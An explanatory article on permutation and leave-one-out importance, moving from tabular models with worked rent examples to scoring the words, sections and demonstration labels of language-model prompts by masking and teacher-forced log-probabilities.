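# Permutation and Leave-One-Out Importance for the Words of a Prompt

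## How feature importance is measured for tabular models

Permutation importance and leave-one-out importance measure how much a machine-learning model relies on one part of its input. To compute either, someone scrambles or removes that part, runs the model again, and records how much the output or the error changes. Statisticians developed these measures for models trained on tables, where each row is a case (a patient, a house, a day) and each column, or feature, holds one fact about it. They can also be applied to language models, which write text in response to an instruction, by treating the words of the instruction as the features. This creates many problems, some of which also occur with tables, where they are easier to see.

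### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when someone shuffles one column's values across the rows of a dataset. The statistician Leo Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), proposed it as a way of looking inside the random forest, a model that pools the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on its own random sample of the rows. Take a trained model $f$, $N$ rows with inputs $x_i$ and true answers $y_i$, and a loss $L$ that measures how far off a prediction is. Write $x_i^{\pi,j}$ for row $i$ after the shuffle of column $j$. The importance of column $j$ is then

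$$\mathrm{PI}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big).$$

Nobody retrains the model between the two measurements. The shuffle keeps the column's values and breaks their link to the rows they came from.

This example uses data on five flats and the model rent = 500 + 10 × size − 50 × distance to the centre. The model is the least-squares fit to these five rows, meaning its coefficients minimise the sum of the squared errors. The loss is the absolute error.

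| Flat | Size (m²) | Distance (km) | True rent | Prediction | Error | Size after shuffle | New prediction | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 50 | 800 | 200 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 890 | 900 | 10 | 70 | 1,100 | 210 |
| C | 40 | 6 | 610 | 600 | 10 | 30 | 500 | 110 |
| D | 70 | 4 | 1,010 | 1,000 | 10 | 60 | 900 | 110 |
| E | 60 | 8 | 690 | 700 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 190 |

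The mean error rises from 8 to 164, so the permutation importance of size is 156. Shuffling the distances instead (to 2, 4, 4, 8 and 6) gives a mean error of 120 and an importance of 112. A column not in the formula, such as the door number, has an importance of zero.

The figure of 156 depends partly on how the shuffle fell. A shuffle that swapped only flats A and C would have given 40. For this reason Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for importance scores, recommend repeating the shuffle and averaging the results.

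Breiman reported the percentage increase in the error rate rather than the difference, but the two are interpreted the same way. In one of his datasets, the task was to predict the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate. A forest trained on that issue alone misclassified 4.3% of the members, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

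### Taking a column away

There are two quite different procedures with "leave one out" in their names. Leave-one-covariate-out importance ("covariate" is another word for column) comes from *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), by Jing Lei and colleagues. They fit a model $\hat\mu$, delete column $j$ from the training data, fit a second model $\hat\mu_{(-j)}$ on what remains, and compare the errors of the two on a new case:

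$$\Delta_j=\big|Y-\hat\mu_{(-j)}(X)\big|-\big|Y-\hat\mu(X)\big|.$$

For the flats, a least-squares fit on distance alone gives roughly rent = 954 − 40.4 × distance. It misses the five rents by about 118 on average, so the leave-one-covariate-out importance of size is about 110, compared with 156 from the shuffle. (With only five rows, none can be held out as new cases, so this figure reuses the training rows.) The shuffle gives a larger figure because the old formula still multiplies the wrong size by 10, while the line refitted without size predicts a middling rent.

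*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that leave-one-covariate-out compares two fitted models and holds neither fixed. It measures how well a learning procedure performs without the column, so the result reflects the data and the procedure as much as any one trained model. It also requires training a new model for every column, which alone rules it out for a large language model.

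For prompts, leave-one-out importance is the change in the model's output when someone removes one part of a single input and keeps the rest. It requires neither refitting the model nor knowing the true answer. But a formula can't produce a number with a value missing, so the removed value has to be replaced, and the measured change depends on the replacement. Replacing flat D's size with the average, 50 m², lowers its predicted rent from 1,000 to 800, a change of 200. The same replacement changes nothing for flat B, which already measures 50 m². Replacing size with zero instead gives changes of 700 for flat D and 500 for flat B.

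### Rows that cannot occur

If the table also has a column for the number of rooms, the two columns are correlated, because larger flats have more rooms. Shuffling the rooms column will eventually give flat A five rooms in 30 square metres. No such flat exists, so the model had none to learn from. The row is an out-of-distribution input, one so unlike the training data that the model's output may be arbitrary, but permutation importance still counts that output. Statisticians use the word extrapolation for prediction outside the region where the data lie. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, give the example of a table with columns for gender and pregnancy. When the pregnancy column is shuffled, the model has to predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

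Their simplest demonstration has two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.9, and an outcome equal to $x_1$ plus a little noise. Since $x_2$ has no influence on the outcome, its score should be zero. The 200 training points lie along a diagonal. Shuffling $x_2$ spreads the points over the whole square, including the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, which has no training points. A decision tree divides the square into compartments and predicts, for any new point, the average outcome of the training points in the same compartment. A compartment that covers an empty corner must extend to one end of the diagonal to include any training points, and which end it reaches depends on where the tree made its cuts. Some trees will therefore predict a low outcome for a point whose $x_1$ is high. Changing $x_2$ alone then changes the forest's prediction, so $x_2$ gets a score above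 zero. Neural networks fail in another way. The predictions of a hundred networks trained on such data varied more the farther a point was from the diagonal, and this variation also raises the error after a shuffle.

The main simulation has ten columns, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a recipe for the outcome that the experimenters wrote themselves:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon,$$

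where $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. With 2,000 rows and ten independent columns, random forests, neural networks and linear models all put the columns in the right order. Hooker and colleagues then tied $x_1$ and $x_2$ together at a correlation of 0.9 and left the recipe alone. The forests and the networks now ranked both columns above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same weight, and frequently above $x_9$, which has a larger one. In a variant with the weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$ cut to 0.8, more data cured the problem when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the inflation shrank with more data but survived even at 5,000 rows.

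The linear models kept the right order throughout, and there is a formula that explains it. For a linear model fitted by least squares, with squared error as the loss, the expected rise in total error over all possible shuffles is

$$2N\,b_j^2\,s_j^2.$$

Here $b_j$ is the coefficient of column $j$ in the fitted formula, and $s_j^2$ is the column's variance, the average squared distance of its values from their mean. For the flats this gives 200,000 for size and 104,000 for distance. The result depends only on the column's own coefficient and variance, not on its correlation with other columns. The fitted formula stays linear in regions without data, and the true formula was linear too, so the extrapolation happened to be correct. Problems arise only when columns are correlated and the model is flexible enough to bend where it has no data.

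How much correlation inflates the scores depends on the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and found the inflation only in the random forest. In their neural network, the two correlated columns got about the same scores as they would have if they were independent.

### Shuffling only among plausible values

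Conditional permutation keeps the trained model but restricts the shuffle. It replaces a value with one drawn from the column's distribution given everything else in the row, which keeps the rows believable. For the flats, a crude version would shuffle sizes only among flats with the same number of rooms. Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed the idea for random forests in 2008.

Conditional permutation also changes what the score means, as Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) warn in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Ordinary permutation tests whether the model uses a column, while conditional permutation tests whether the column adds anything to the others. Borgonovo and colleagues worked out the correct conditional scores for the ten-column simulation from its known recipe. When the columns are independent, $x_1$ and $x_3$ both score 0.1667. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated at 0.9,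 $x_3$ hardly changes (0.1756), but $x_1$ drops to 0.0332. Although its weight in the recipe is still 1, $x_1$ loses four fifths of its importance because most of it can be predicted from $x_2$.

Breiman had found the same difference in 2001. On a table of diabetes patients, shuffling ranked variable 2 as by far the most important, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest using variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 lowered it to 26.4%. Variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2, so a forest trained on both uses both, even though it would do almost as well with variable 2 alone.

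In the extreme case of two identical columns, each determines the other, so the only plausible replacement for a value is the value itself. Both columns then get a conditional score of zero, even if the model relies on them entirely. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) treats this as a defect, arguing that conditional permutation can substantially underestimate the importance of strongly correlated columns. That seems right if the aim is to audit a particular trained model, but a low score for a redundant column is correct if the aim is to decide which columns are worth collecting.

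Hooker and colleagues found that conditional permutation ranked the columns in the same order as leave-one-covariate-out, and they recommend both conditioning and refitting when there is enough compute. Refitting after an ordinary shuffle is not enough, because it had a false positive rate well above the intended 5% when they tested whether a set of pure noise columns mattered. The choice of method can matter in practice. In a 14-column table of hourly bicycle hire, temperature looked important by Breiman's original measure but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new forest.

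### When the cheap score will do

Conditional permutation takes more work than a plain shuffle because it requires a model of how each column depends on the others. In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) offer a test that indicates whether a random forest needs this extra work. Before training, they add a column of random numbers that is independent of everything else. After training, they shuffle each column in turn and measure how far the altered rows lie from the training rows that share a compartment with them in the trees. Shuffling the random column sets the baseline, since it cannot produce an impossible combination. If shuffling a real column moves rows significantly further than the baseline, the forest is extrapolating and the column's score is suspect.

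On simulated tables of 500 rows with two columns correlated at 0.75, the test gave those two columns p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002 (the p-value is the chance of a gap that large if there were no extrapolation). The independent columns had median p-values well above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.25, the inflation was slight and the test usually did not detect extrapolation. The test breaks down as the number of columns grows, because distances become similar in many dimensions. For gene data, which can have 12,600 columns and barely a hundred patients, Foote and Krizanc first had to compress the columns into a handful of combinations.

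Their evaluation calls for some caution because it takes the conditional score as the truth and counts any excess of the ordinary score over it as inflation. The two scores would differ for correlated columns even with a perfect model, as the drop from 0.1667 to 0.0332 shows, so part of the gap comes from the difference in definition, not from error. The distances are better evidence because they measure extrapolation directly.

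Borgonovo and colleagues change how the column is shuffled. Their main method converts every column to a bell-shaped scale and predicts the column of interest from the others. It then shuffles only the part the prediction leaves unexplained, adds it back to the prediction, and converts the result to the original units. A second method uses "knockoffs", artificial columns that imitate the original column's relation to the other columns. In the ten-column simulation, both methods came close to the true conditional scores for the linear model and the neural network, but their scores for the forest were more scattered. A third method, which moves each value only to the edges of a narrow interval around it, did not reproduce the true scores.

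Their most striking example is a table of 506 records of Boston house prices. The model was a linear regression that also included products of pairs of columns, so it could fit nonlinear relationships. Ordinary permutation made the share of land zoned for large plots the most important column, with a score of about 220. That score is suspiciously high, because the variance of the prices is about 84, so always predicting the average price would give a mean squared error of only 84. The score fell to 0.72 under the main restricted method and to 54 under knockoffs, which is still 75 times the restricted score. Conditional scores depend on an accurate model of how the columns vary together, and both methods carry a mathematical guarantee only if the columns, once on the bell-shaped scale, jointly follow a multivariate bell curve, which house data may not do.

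### Scoring a single row

All the permutation scores so far are averages over a table. Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, define a conditional score for one row, with the trained model held fixed, which brings the method closer to the situation of a single prompt. Let $g$ be the model, $z$ the value of interest, $x$ the rest of the row, and $Z'$ a plausible replacement for $z$ given $x$. With squared error the score splits into two parts:

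$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(Z',x)-g(z,x))^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}\big[g(Z',x)\big]+\big(g(z,x)-\mathbb{E}[g(Z',x)]\big)^2.$$

The variance measures how much the output differs among the plausible replacements, and the squared term measures how far the actual output is from their average. Suppose the rest of flat D's row makes 60, 70 and 80 m² equally plausible, giving predicted rents of 900, 1,000 and 1,100. Flat D has 70 m², so its prediction equals the average, the squared term is zero, and the score is just the variance, about 6,667. If it had 80 m², the squared term would add 10,000. Only the squared term corresponds to leaving the column out. The two terms are equal when averaged over the population, so with squared error and the best possible predictors, conditional permutation gives exactly twice the leave-one-covariate-out score.

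A score of zero is ambiguous here. Wang and colleagues list three possible causes: the model does not use the column for that row, the other columns already determine it, or every plausible replacement happens to produce the same output. They also warn that two columns with overlapping information, such as temperature and season, can each score low while mattering a great deal as a pair, and so they score groups of columns as well. (Shapley values, which average a column's contribution over all the orders in which the columns could be added, are another way of dividing the credit.)

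### Terms for language models

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually several. The prompt is the text that the model receives and continues or answers. In many products, the developer puts a system prompt before the user's text to give standing instructions about the model's role, tone or limits. The model uses all the text so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

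Temperature is a setting that controls how the software picks each token. If a token has probability $p$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ its probability is proportional to $p^{1/T}$. Three candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token. At any higher temperature, the same prompt can produce a different text on every run.

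## What takes the place of a column when the input is a prompt

Permutation importance requires a table in which each column holds the same kind of fact in every row, there are enough rows to shuffle, and each row has a true answer for measuring error. The true answer is the easiest of these to give up, because a change in the model's output can be measured without one. *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (2026) describes shuffling a feature within a batch of cases and recording the change in either the loss or the model's output.

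Someone with a prompt usually has a single text and wants to know which of its words matter. Word positions don't make useful columns, because the same position can hold unrelated kinds of words in different prompts. For example, the fourth word is an adverb in the system prompt "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python" and a noun in "You are a nurse". Swapping the two turns the first prompt into "Answer concisely and nurse suggest using Python".

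Adding rows doesn't help if the system prompt is the part of interest. A product typically sends the same system prompt with every user's question. In a table with one row per question, each word of the system prompt would be a column with the same value in every row. Shuffling that column changes nothing, so each of these words would get a permutation importance of zero, however closely the model followed the instructions.

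### Templates with slots

Prompts that come from one template do have columns. "Write to {name} about {subject}" has two slots, and every filled-in copy is a row:

| Prompt | Name | Subject | Subject after shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the landlord | the broken boiler | the missing payment |
| 2 | my grandmother | the birthday party | the broken boiler |
| 3 | the bank | the missing payment | the school trip |
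| 4 | the head teacher | the school trip | the birthday party |

Suppose the model writes letters of 140, 90, 160 and 120 words for the original prompts, and of 150, 110, 130 and 100 words after the shuffle. The average absolute change is 20 words. This is a literal permutation. If each letter had a target length, the same shuffle would also raise the error, as it did for the flats.

Every shuffled prompt is grammatical because all the fillers of a slot are phrases of the same type, but some prompts are implausible. Few people write to their bank about a school trip, for example, and the model's response to that request may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones. Shuffling a column causes the same problem when it produces the five-room flat of 30 square metres.

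Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, added slots of this kind to Captum, an open-source library for explaining models. In their example, the prompt introduces Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, and the model completes it with his likely hobbies. The name, city, state, occupation and pronoun are slots. For each slot, the user supplies either a substitute (Seattle for Palm Coast, doctor for lawyer) or a list from which the software draws at random. Drawing at random for a single prompt is roughly equivalent to shuffling a column in a table, which also replaces a value with another from the same column. Changing only the city would put Seattle in Florida, so the library lets users change the city and state as a pair.

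The slots can also come from a real table. In *TabLLM*, Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2022) wrote table rows out as text ("The age is 42. The education is Master.") and had a language model classify them. One test attached the column names to the wrong values. Another exchanged the values within each column by a fixed rule, so that every "Master" became, say, "Doctorate". Both changes hurt performance when the model had seen few or no training examples, and exchanging the values hurt it more. With a few hundred examples, the gap had almost closed.

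Both tests apply a fixed rule, which puts the information into a code that a model can learn, whereas Breiman's shuffle destroys information. That probably explains the recovery. *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern for one table whose column headers were shuffled. Correct headers helped most when there was little data.

A looser way to get aligned columns is to describe each prompt by which features are present. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) does this for many templates and computes Shapley values for the features. The most important features varied considerably. The method requires a family of prompts, which someone with a single free-text prompt doesn't have.

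### Reordering the words of a text

In research on language models, "permutation" often means reordering the words within one text instead. *Bring Your Own Data!* (2023) gives an example that swaps "to" and "PlayStation", so a sentence about a game studio begins "Media.Vision would return PlayStation the franchise". The models' output changed more with more swaps.

A shuffling test keeps every word, so it measures how much a model relies on order, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reviews experiments on older models trained to fill in blanked-out words. Shuffling hardly affected those models, even when it destroyed the grammar that the task depended on. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), scrambling the input lowered performance on nearly all tasks, but the loss was small or absent once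 a language model had guessed the original order. A small effect from shuffling therefore doesn't prove that order carries no information for the model, because the model may be able to put the words back in order.

The details of the shuffle also matter. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined models that still performed well after others had trained them on shuffled sentences. The earlier experimenters had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a rare word stayed together and in order, and the models picked up some information about order from them. Ravishankar and colleagues also found a variety of tasks that do require word order.

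Reordering larger blocks of a prompt gives equally mixed results. *The Power of Order* (2026) rearranges a table inside a prompt to mislead the model. In one example, the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the input) to the correct cell fell by more than a factor of four. *LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection* (2025) reports no significant difference between two random orderings of the same prompt across 22 comparisons. The two findings are compatible because only the first involves an order chosen to mislead the model.

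None of these experiments scores individual words. A swap moves two words but leaves both in the prompt. Moving "concisely" to the end of the sentence shows little about whether the word matters.

### Shuffling the labels of worked examples

A third kind of permutation is much closer to Breiman's. Many prompts include demonstrations, which are worked examples placed before the real question. For example, a prompt might contain eight film reviews, each marked positive or negative, followed by a ninth for the model to mark. All three conditions hold here because the demonstrations are rows, their labels form an aligned column, and the ninth review has a right answer.

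Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave 16 demonstrations to six language models, the largest being GPT-3, and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. Performance on up to 26 datasets fell by only 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions. They sampled labels instead of shuffling them, so the mix of labels could change. When they drew labels in their true proportions, which is closer to a shuffle, the drop was even smaller.

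This result may understate how much the labels matter, though it resembles the result for a column with almost no importance. Random labels are a weak disturbance because, with two equally common labels, half of the demonstrations keep the right one by chance. When every label was wrong, one of the models, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points in classification. Models that predict the label directly from the input lost 5 to 16 points when the labels were random English words. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which answers are possible, what the inputs look like and what format to use.

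*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reexamined the experiments and found that the insensitivity to labels did not hold in every setting. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that random labels significantly lowered performance on almost all datasets when the demonstrations resembled the test question. The number of possible labels may matter too. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) asked three models to sort descriptions using four labels (dog, cat, bird and fish). Accuracy was 78–92% with balanced, correct labels, 45–73% with random ones, and zero when all eight demonstrations carried the same wrong label.

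Flipping every label is a stronger test than shuffling. A model that relied entirely on the demonstrations would score far below chance, while one that ignored them would lose no accuracy. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that large models fell well below 50%, while small ones lost only a little. But small models can lose much more. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters eight film reviews with flipped labels. Its accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 92.5% for correct labels. This is about chance, so the model neither adopted the flipped labels nor ignored them.

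In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the labels in the demonstrations given to two models that take recorded speech as input, so that each clip got the label of another clip. Transcription became noticeably worse, but recognition of the speaker's emotion hardly changed. A transcript of the wrong clip shows the model only the format. Piao and colleagues point out that there are only four possible emotions, so the emotion labels show the model the possible answers even when they are attached to the wrong clips.

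So prompts with demonstrations allow a real permutation test, but it measures how much the model relies on the pairing of inputs with labels. The test doesn't extend to the words of an instruction, because there are no other rows to swap them with.

### What counts as one part of a prompt

Only leave-one-out importance remains for free text, and it requires deciding what counts as a part. Tokens are the obvious choice for software, but they often don't suit people. Miglani and colleagues note that changing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" produces a city that doesn't exist, and that some models split "spending" into two tokens, the second of which is "ending". Word boundaries can also be ambiguous. *Think or Step-by-Step?* (Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami, 2025) splits prompts at spaces, so "step-by-step" gets a single score and the word "step" within it gets none.

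The part of the prompt that takes the place of a column can also be a whole section. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, studied how models plan, for instance when stacking blocks into a required arrangement. They divided the block-stacking prompts into the possible actions, the constraints on those actions, and the question. They call their method permutation feature importance and cite Breiman, but they replace a section with an empty token rather than permuting it, then measure how far the probability of each step of the plan falls.

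The constraints scored below 25 out of 100. Yet when Xie and colleagues left them out and had Llama 3.1 70B plan from scratch, the share of block problems it solved dropped from 38.8% to 9.8%. The score is calculated for each step of an existing plan with the earlier steps still in view, and those steps may already reveal much of what the constraints require. A low score for a section therefore doesn't mean the model could do without it.

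Testing larger parts takes fewer runs and leaves the remaining text more readable, but it can't show which word mattered. One compromise is to test sections first, then test paragraphs, sentences and words only within the sections that matter.

A score can also describe one prompt or many. Statisticians call a score for a single input local and an average over many inputs global. Permutation importance is global, while the scores in the Captum example are local. The Captum scores also have signs. The mention of Palm Coast scored +1.08 for golf as one of Dave's hobbies and −0.88 for hiking.

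A useful compromise for prompts is to keep the instruction fixed and average over the questions that come with it. Gohari Sadr and colleagues did this for instructions such as "Let's think step-by-step", using 150 problems from each dataset. They altered one word at a time and, for problems with a definite answer, counted how often the model's answer changed. This count treats a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong, so it does not measure a rise in error, even though the true answers exist. The important word was "step-by-step" for mathematics but "think" for some other reasoning problems, so an average over questions is informative only about questions of that kind.

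### Whether deleting text amounts to refitting

Retraining makes leave-one-covariate-out importance impractical for large models, but models like TabPFN don't need it. TabPFN is a neural network that takes an entire training table and the rows to predict as input. Its parameters were fixed by training on about 10 million artificial tables. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* that deleting a column from this input and running the network again gives the exact leave-one-covariate-out score without retraining.

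Deleting text from a prompt is partly like a refit, because a language model conditions on whatever text it is given. The rent formula needed some number for the missing size, but a language model can respond to a shorter prompt with nothing in the gap. Deleting the sentence "Answer in French." leaves a prompt that someone might well have written, and the model responds as if the sentence had never been there. Like a refit, deletion also assigns little importance to a sentence that only repeats another one.

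Deleting part of a prompt is less like deleting a column the smaller the part is. TabPFN was trained on a wide range of tables, and removing a column still leaves a table. Language models learn mostly from complete sentences, but deleting a verb often leaves an incomplete one. Deleting a demonstration instead corresponds to removing a row of the training data, which Rundel and colleagues measure with a separate score for the value of data.

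### Masking the words of a system prompt

*Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs* (Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues, 2024) scores each word of a system prompt with a method inspired by permutation importance. Its removal method (the rule for making a word absent) is masking, which replaces the word with a fixed placeholder, in this case an underscore.

Hackmann and colleagues use the example system prompt "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python". The model first answers a user's question several times with this prompt intact. Then an underscore replaces "Answer", so the prompt begins "_ concisely and always", and the model answers the same question the same number of times. Next, "Answer" is restored and the underscore replaces "concisely", and so on through the prompt. Small words such as "and" are replaced too, although Hackmann and colleagues would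 skip them in practice to save money. With seven words and three answers per version, one question requires 24 answers, including the three for the intact prompt.

A text score, meaning a number computed from the generated text, then turns each answer into something that can be subtracted. Write $s$ for the system prompt, $s_k$ for the same prompt with word $k$ masked, $u_1,\dots,u_M$ for the user inputs, $m_i(s,u_j)$ for the model's $i$-th answer out of $N$, and $f$ for the text score. The importance of word $k$ is

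$$w(k)=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big|f\big(m_i(s,u_j)\big)-f\big(m_i(s_k,u_j)\big)\Big|.$$

Suppose $f$ counts words and there is one question. With the prompt intact the model writes answers of 60, 70 and 65 words, and with "concisely" masked it writes 150, 140 and 175. The differences are 90, 70 and 110, so the importance of "concisely" is 90 words. (A word with no effect at all would usually score above zero too, since answers vary from run to run.)

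The same word can have different importances depending on the choice of $f$, which can be any function that assigns a number to a text. Hackmann and colleagues used three: the word count, the Flesch reading-ease formula, which is higher for easier text, and topic similarity, which estimates how close an answer is in meaning to a given topic. Masking "Python" might barely change the length of an answer but greatly reduce its similarity to the topic of programming. The method needs only the model's output text, so it also works on models whose inner workings are secret.

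### The suffix experiment

Nobody knows the true importance of a word in a prompt, so Hackmann and colleagues tested their score indirectly. They added a short instruction as a suffix to a system prompt, measured how much it changed the output, and checked whether the change was larger when at least one word in the suffix had a high importance score.

They used two sets of prompts. For the first, GPT-4 wrote three roles (such as "You are a surgeon") and three questions on each of 112 topics, and the experimenters paired roles and questions on related topics. The second took its questions from SQuAD 2, a collection of questions written by people, some of them unanswerable, and always used the system prompt "Answer truthfully." Each set had three suffixes, and each suffix was meant to affect one text score in particular:

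| Prompts | Suffix | Text score it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Give a detailed answer | Word count |
| Roles | Prefer technical terms | Reading ease |
| Roles | Focus on how [COMPANY] could help | Similarity to the company |
| SQuAD 2 | Respond in the form of a long story | Word count |
| SQuAD 2 | Explain the answer like I am five | Reading ease |
| SQuAD 2 | Describe if there are any relationships to AI research | Similarity to "AI" |

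The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B. Each system prompt came with one user input, and the models gave three answers per version at a temperature of 1. Hackmann and colleagues computed all three text scores for every answer, which gives 36 combinations of model, prompt set, suffix and score. For each combination they plotted the effect of the whole suffix against the highest importance of any word in it.

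The correlation was positive in all 36 cases. The highest word importance was usually larger than the effect of the whole suffix, as Hackmann and colleagues had expected. One word may raise a text score while another lowers it, so the whole suffix can have little effect even when each of those words has a large one.

The exception was the suffix "Respond in the form of a long story", when tested with GPT-3.5 Turbo on the SQuAD 2 questions and measured by word count. In that case, the whole suffix usually had a larger effect than any single word in it. Hackmann and colleagues suspect that "long" and "story" both lengthen the answer and that the effect depends on the full suffix, which masking one word at a time can't capture.

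A positive correlation is fairly weak evidence here. Some questions allow answers of very different lengths, and for those questions almost any change to the prompt will change the word count a lot. The effect of the suffix and the importance of its words would then be correlated even if the method were poor at telling words apart. The test also uses only the highest score in the suffix, regardless of which word has it. In "Give a detailed answer", a high score for "a" would count as much as a high score for "detailed".

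Hackmann and colleagues say they had too few results from Llama 2 to be certain that the method works as well on that model. Both models date from 2023 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure doesn't depend on the model.

### How far this is from permutation importance

The method replaces each masked word with the same underscore, so it measures leave-one-out importance rather than permutation importance. A shuffle gives each row a value from another row, but a system prompt has no other rows. The closest equivalent for the flats is replacing a size with zero. The underscore may also have effects of its own.

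The formula also has no error term. A high importance means the answers changed, whether they became better, worse or just different. Permutation importance would require a right answer for each question, and the prompt "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python" has no single right response.

The absolute value also discards the direction of the change. If masking "concisely" makes answers 90 words longer and masking "Python" makes them 90 words shorter, because the model no longer includes code, both words score 90. Permutation importance keeps its sign, and a negative value means that the model does better with the column scrambled. Xie and colleagues found that the constraints in prompts had a negative score for a small model, Qwen2-7B, and that leaving them out raised its success rate from 2.4% to 3.6%. Absolute values would not have shown whether the constraints helped or hurt.

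Importance can still be averaged over rows as it is for a table, with user inputs as the rows. Hackmann and colleagues warn that a word's importance depends on the user's question, which is a good reason to average over many questions. Their experiment used one question per system prompt, so each score is local to that question.

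## Scoring a change in generated text

The rent formula returns one number per flat, so the effect of changing the size can be found by subtraction. A language model returns text, which may differ on each run. Measuring the effect of a word therefore requires turning texts into numbers and separating that effect from the ordinary variation between runs.

There are two ways to score the change. Fixed-response scoring keeps the model's original answer and measures how much less probable it becomes when the word is removed. Regenerated-text scoring runs the model again on the altered prompt and compares the new answers with the old ones.

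### Holding the response fixed

Since a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, software can feed an existing answer back to the model and read off the probability of each token in turn, a procedure known as teacher forcing. Write $P$ for the prompt, $P_{\setminus k}$ for the prompt without word $k$, and $r_1,\dots,r_m$ for the tokens of the original answer. The score of word $k$ is the average fall in log-probability:

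$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Big[\log p(r_t\mid P,r_{<t})-\log p(r_t\mid P_{\setminus k},r_{<t})\Big],$$

where $r_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a French cheese" and the answer is "Brie is a soft cheese", with one token per word. Removing "French" lowers the probability of "Brie" from 0.4 to 0.05. The other four tokens keep their probabilities because the model can still predict them from "Brie". The answer's log-probability therefore falls by ln 8, or 2.08 nats, an average of 0.42 per token.

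Researchers compute the score in different ways. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, add up the falls in log-probability, while *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) averages them per token. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, take the absolute value because a word also influences an answer if removing it makes the answer more likely. They count a change of at least 0.1 nats per token as substantial. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets any rise to zero.

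Nothing is sampled after the original answer, so the score is the same every time. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives this as its reason for using teacher forcing. The method also takes fairly little computation, with one pass through the model for the full prompt and one for each part removed. Liu and colleagues save about half of that computation by reusing intermediate results for the text before the removed part. They also had models with 1 to 8 billion parameters score the answers of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the scores correlated highly with the large model's own. Combining such shortcuts made scoring up to 30 times faster than generating the answer.

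The main obstacle is access to the model's probabilities. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are easy to get when a model runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. A smaller model could stand in for a closed one, but the evidence from Liu and colleagues covers only stand-ins from the same family, and the closed model's vendor may not have released any.

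### What a fixed response hides

If the answer about Brie were 100 tokens long, the same fall of 2.08 nats would average 0.02 per token. That is well below the threshold of 0.1, even though "French" decided which cheese the whole answer was about. The early tokens of an answer often determine what comes later, and fixed-response scoring supplies them, so the model doesn't have to generate them. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a similar problem in training, where a model that always sees the correct earlier tokens can predict the later ones without learning to plan.

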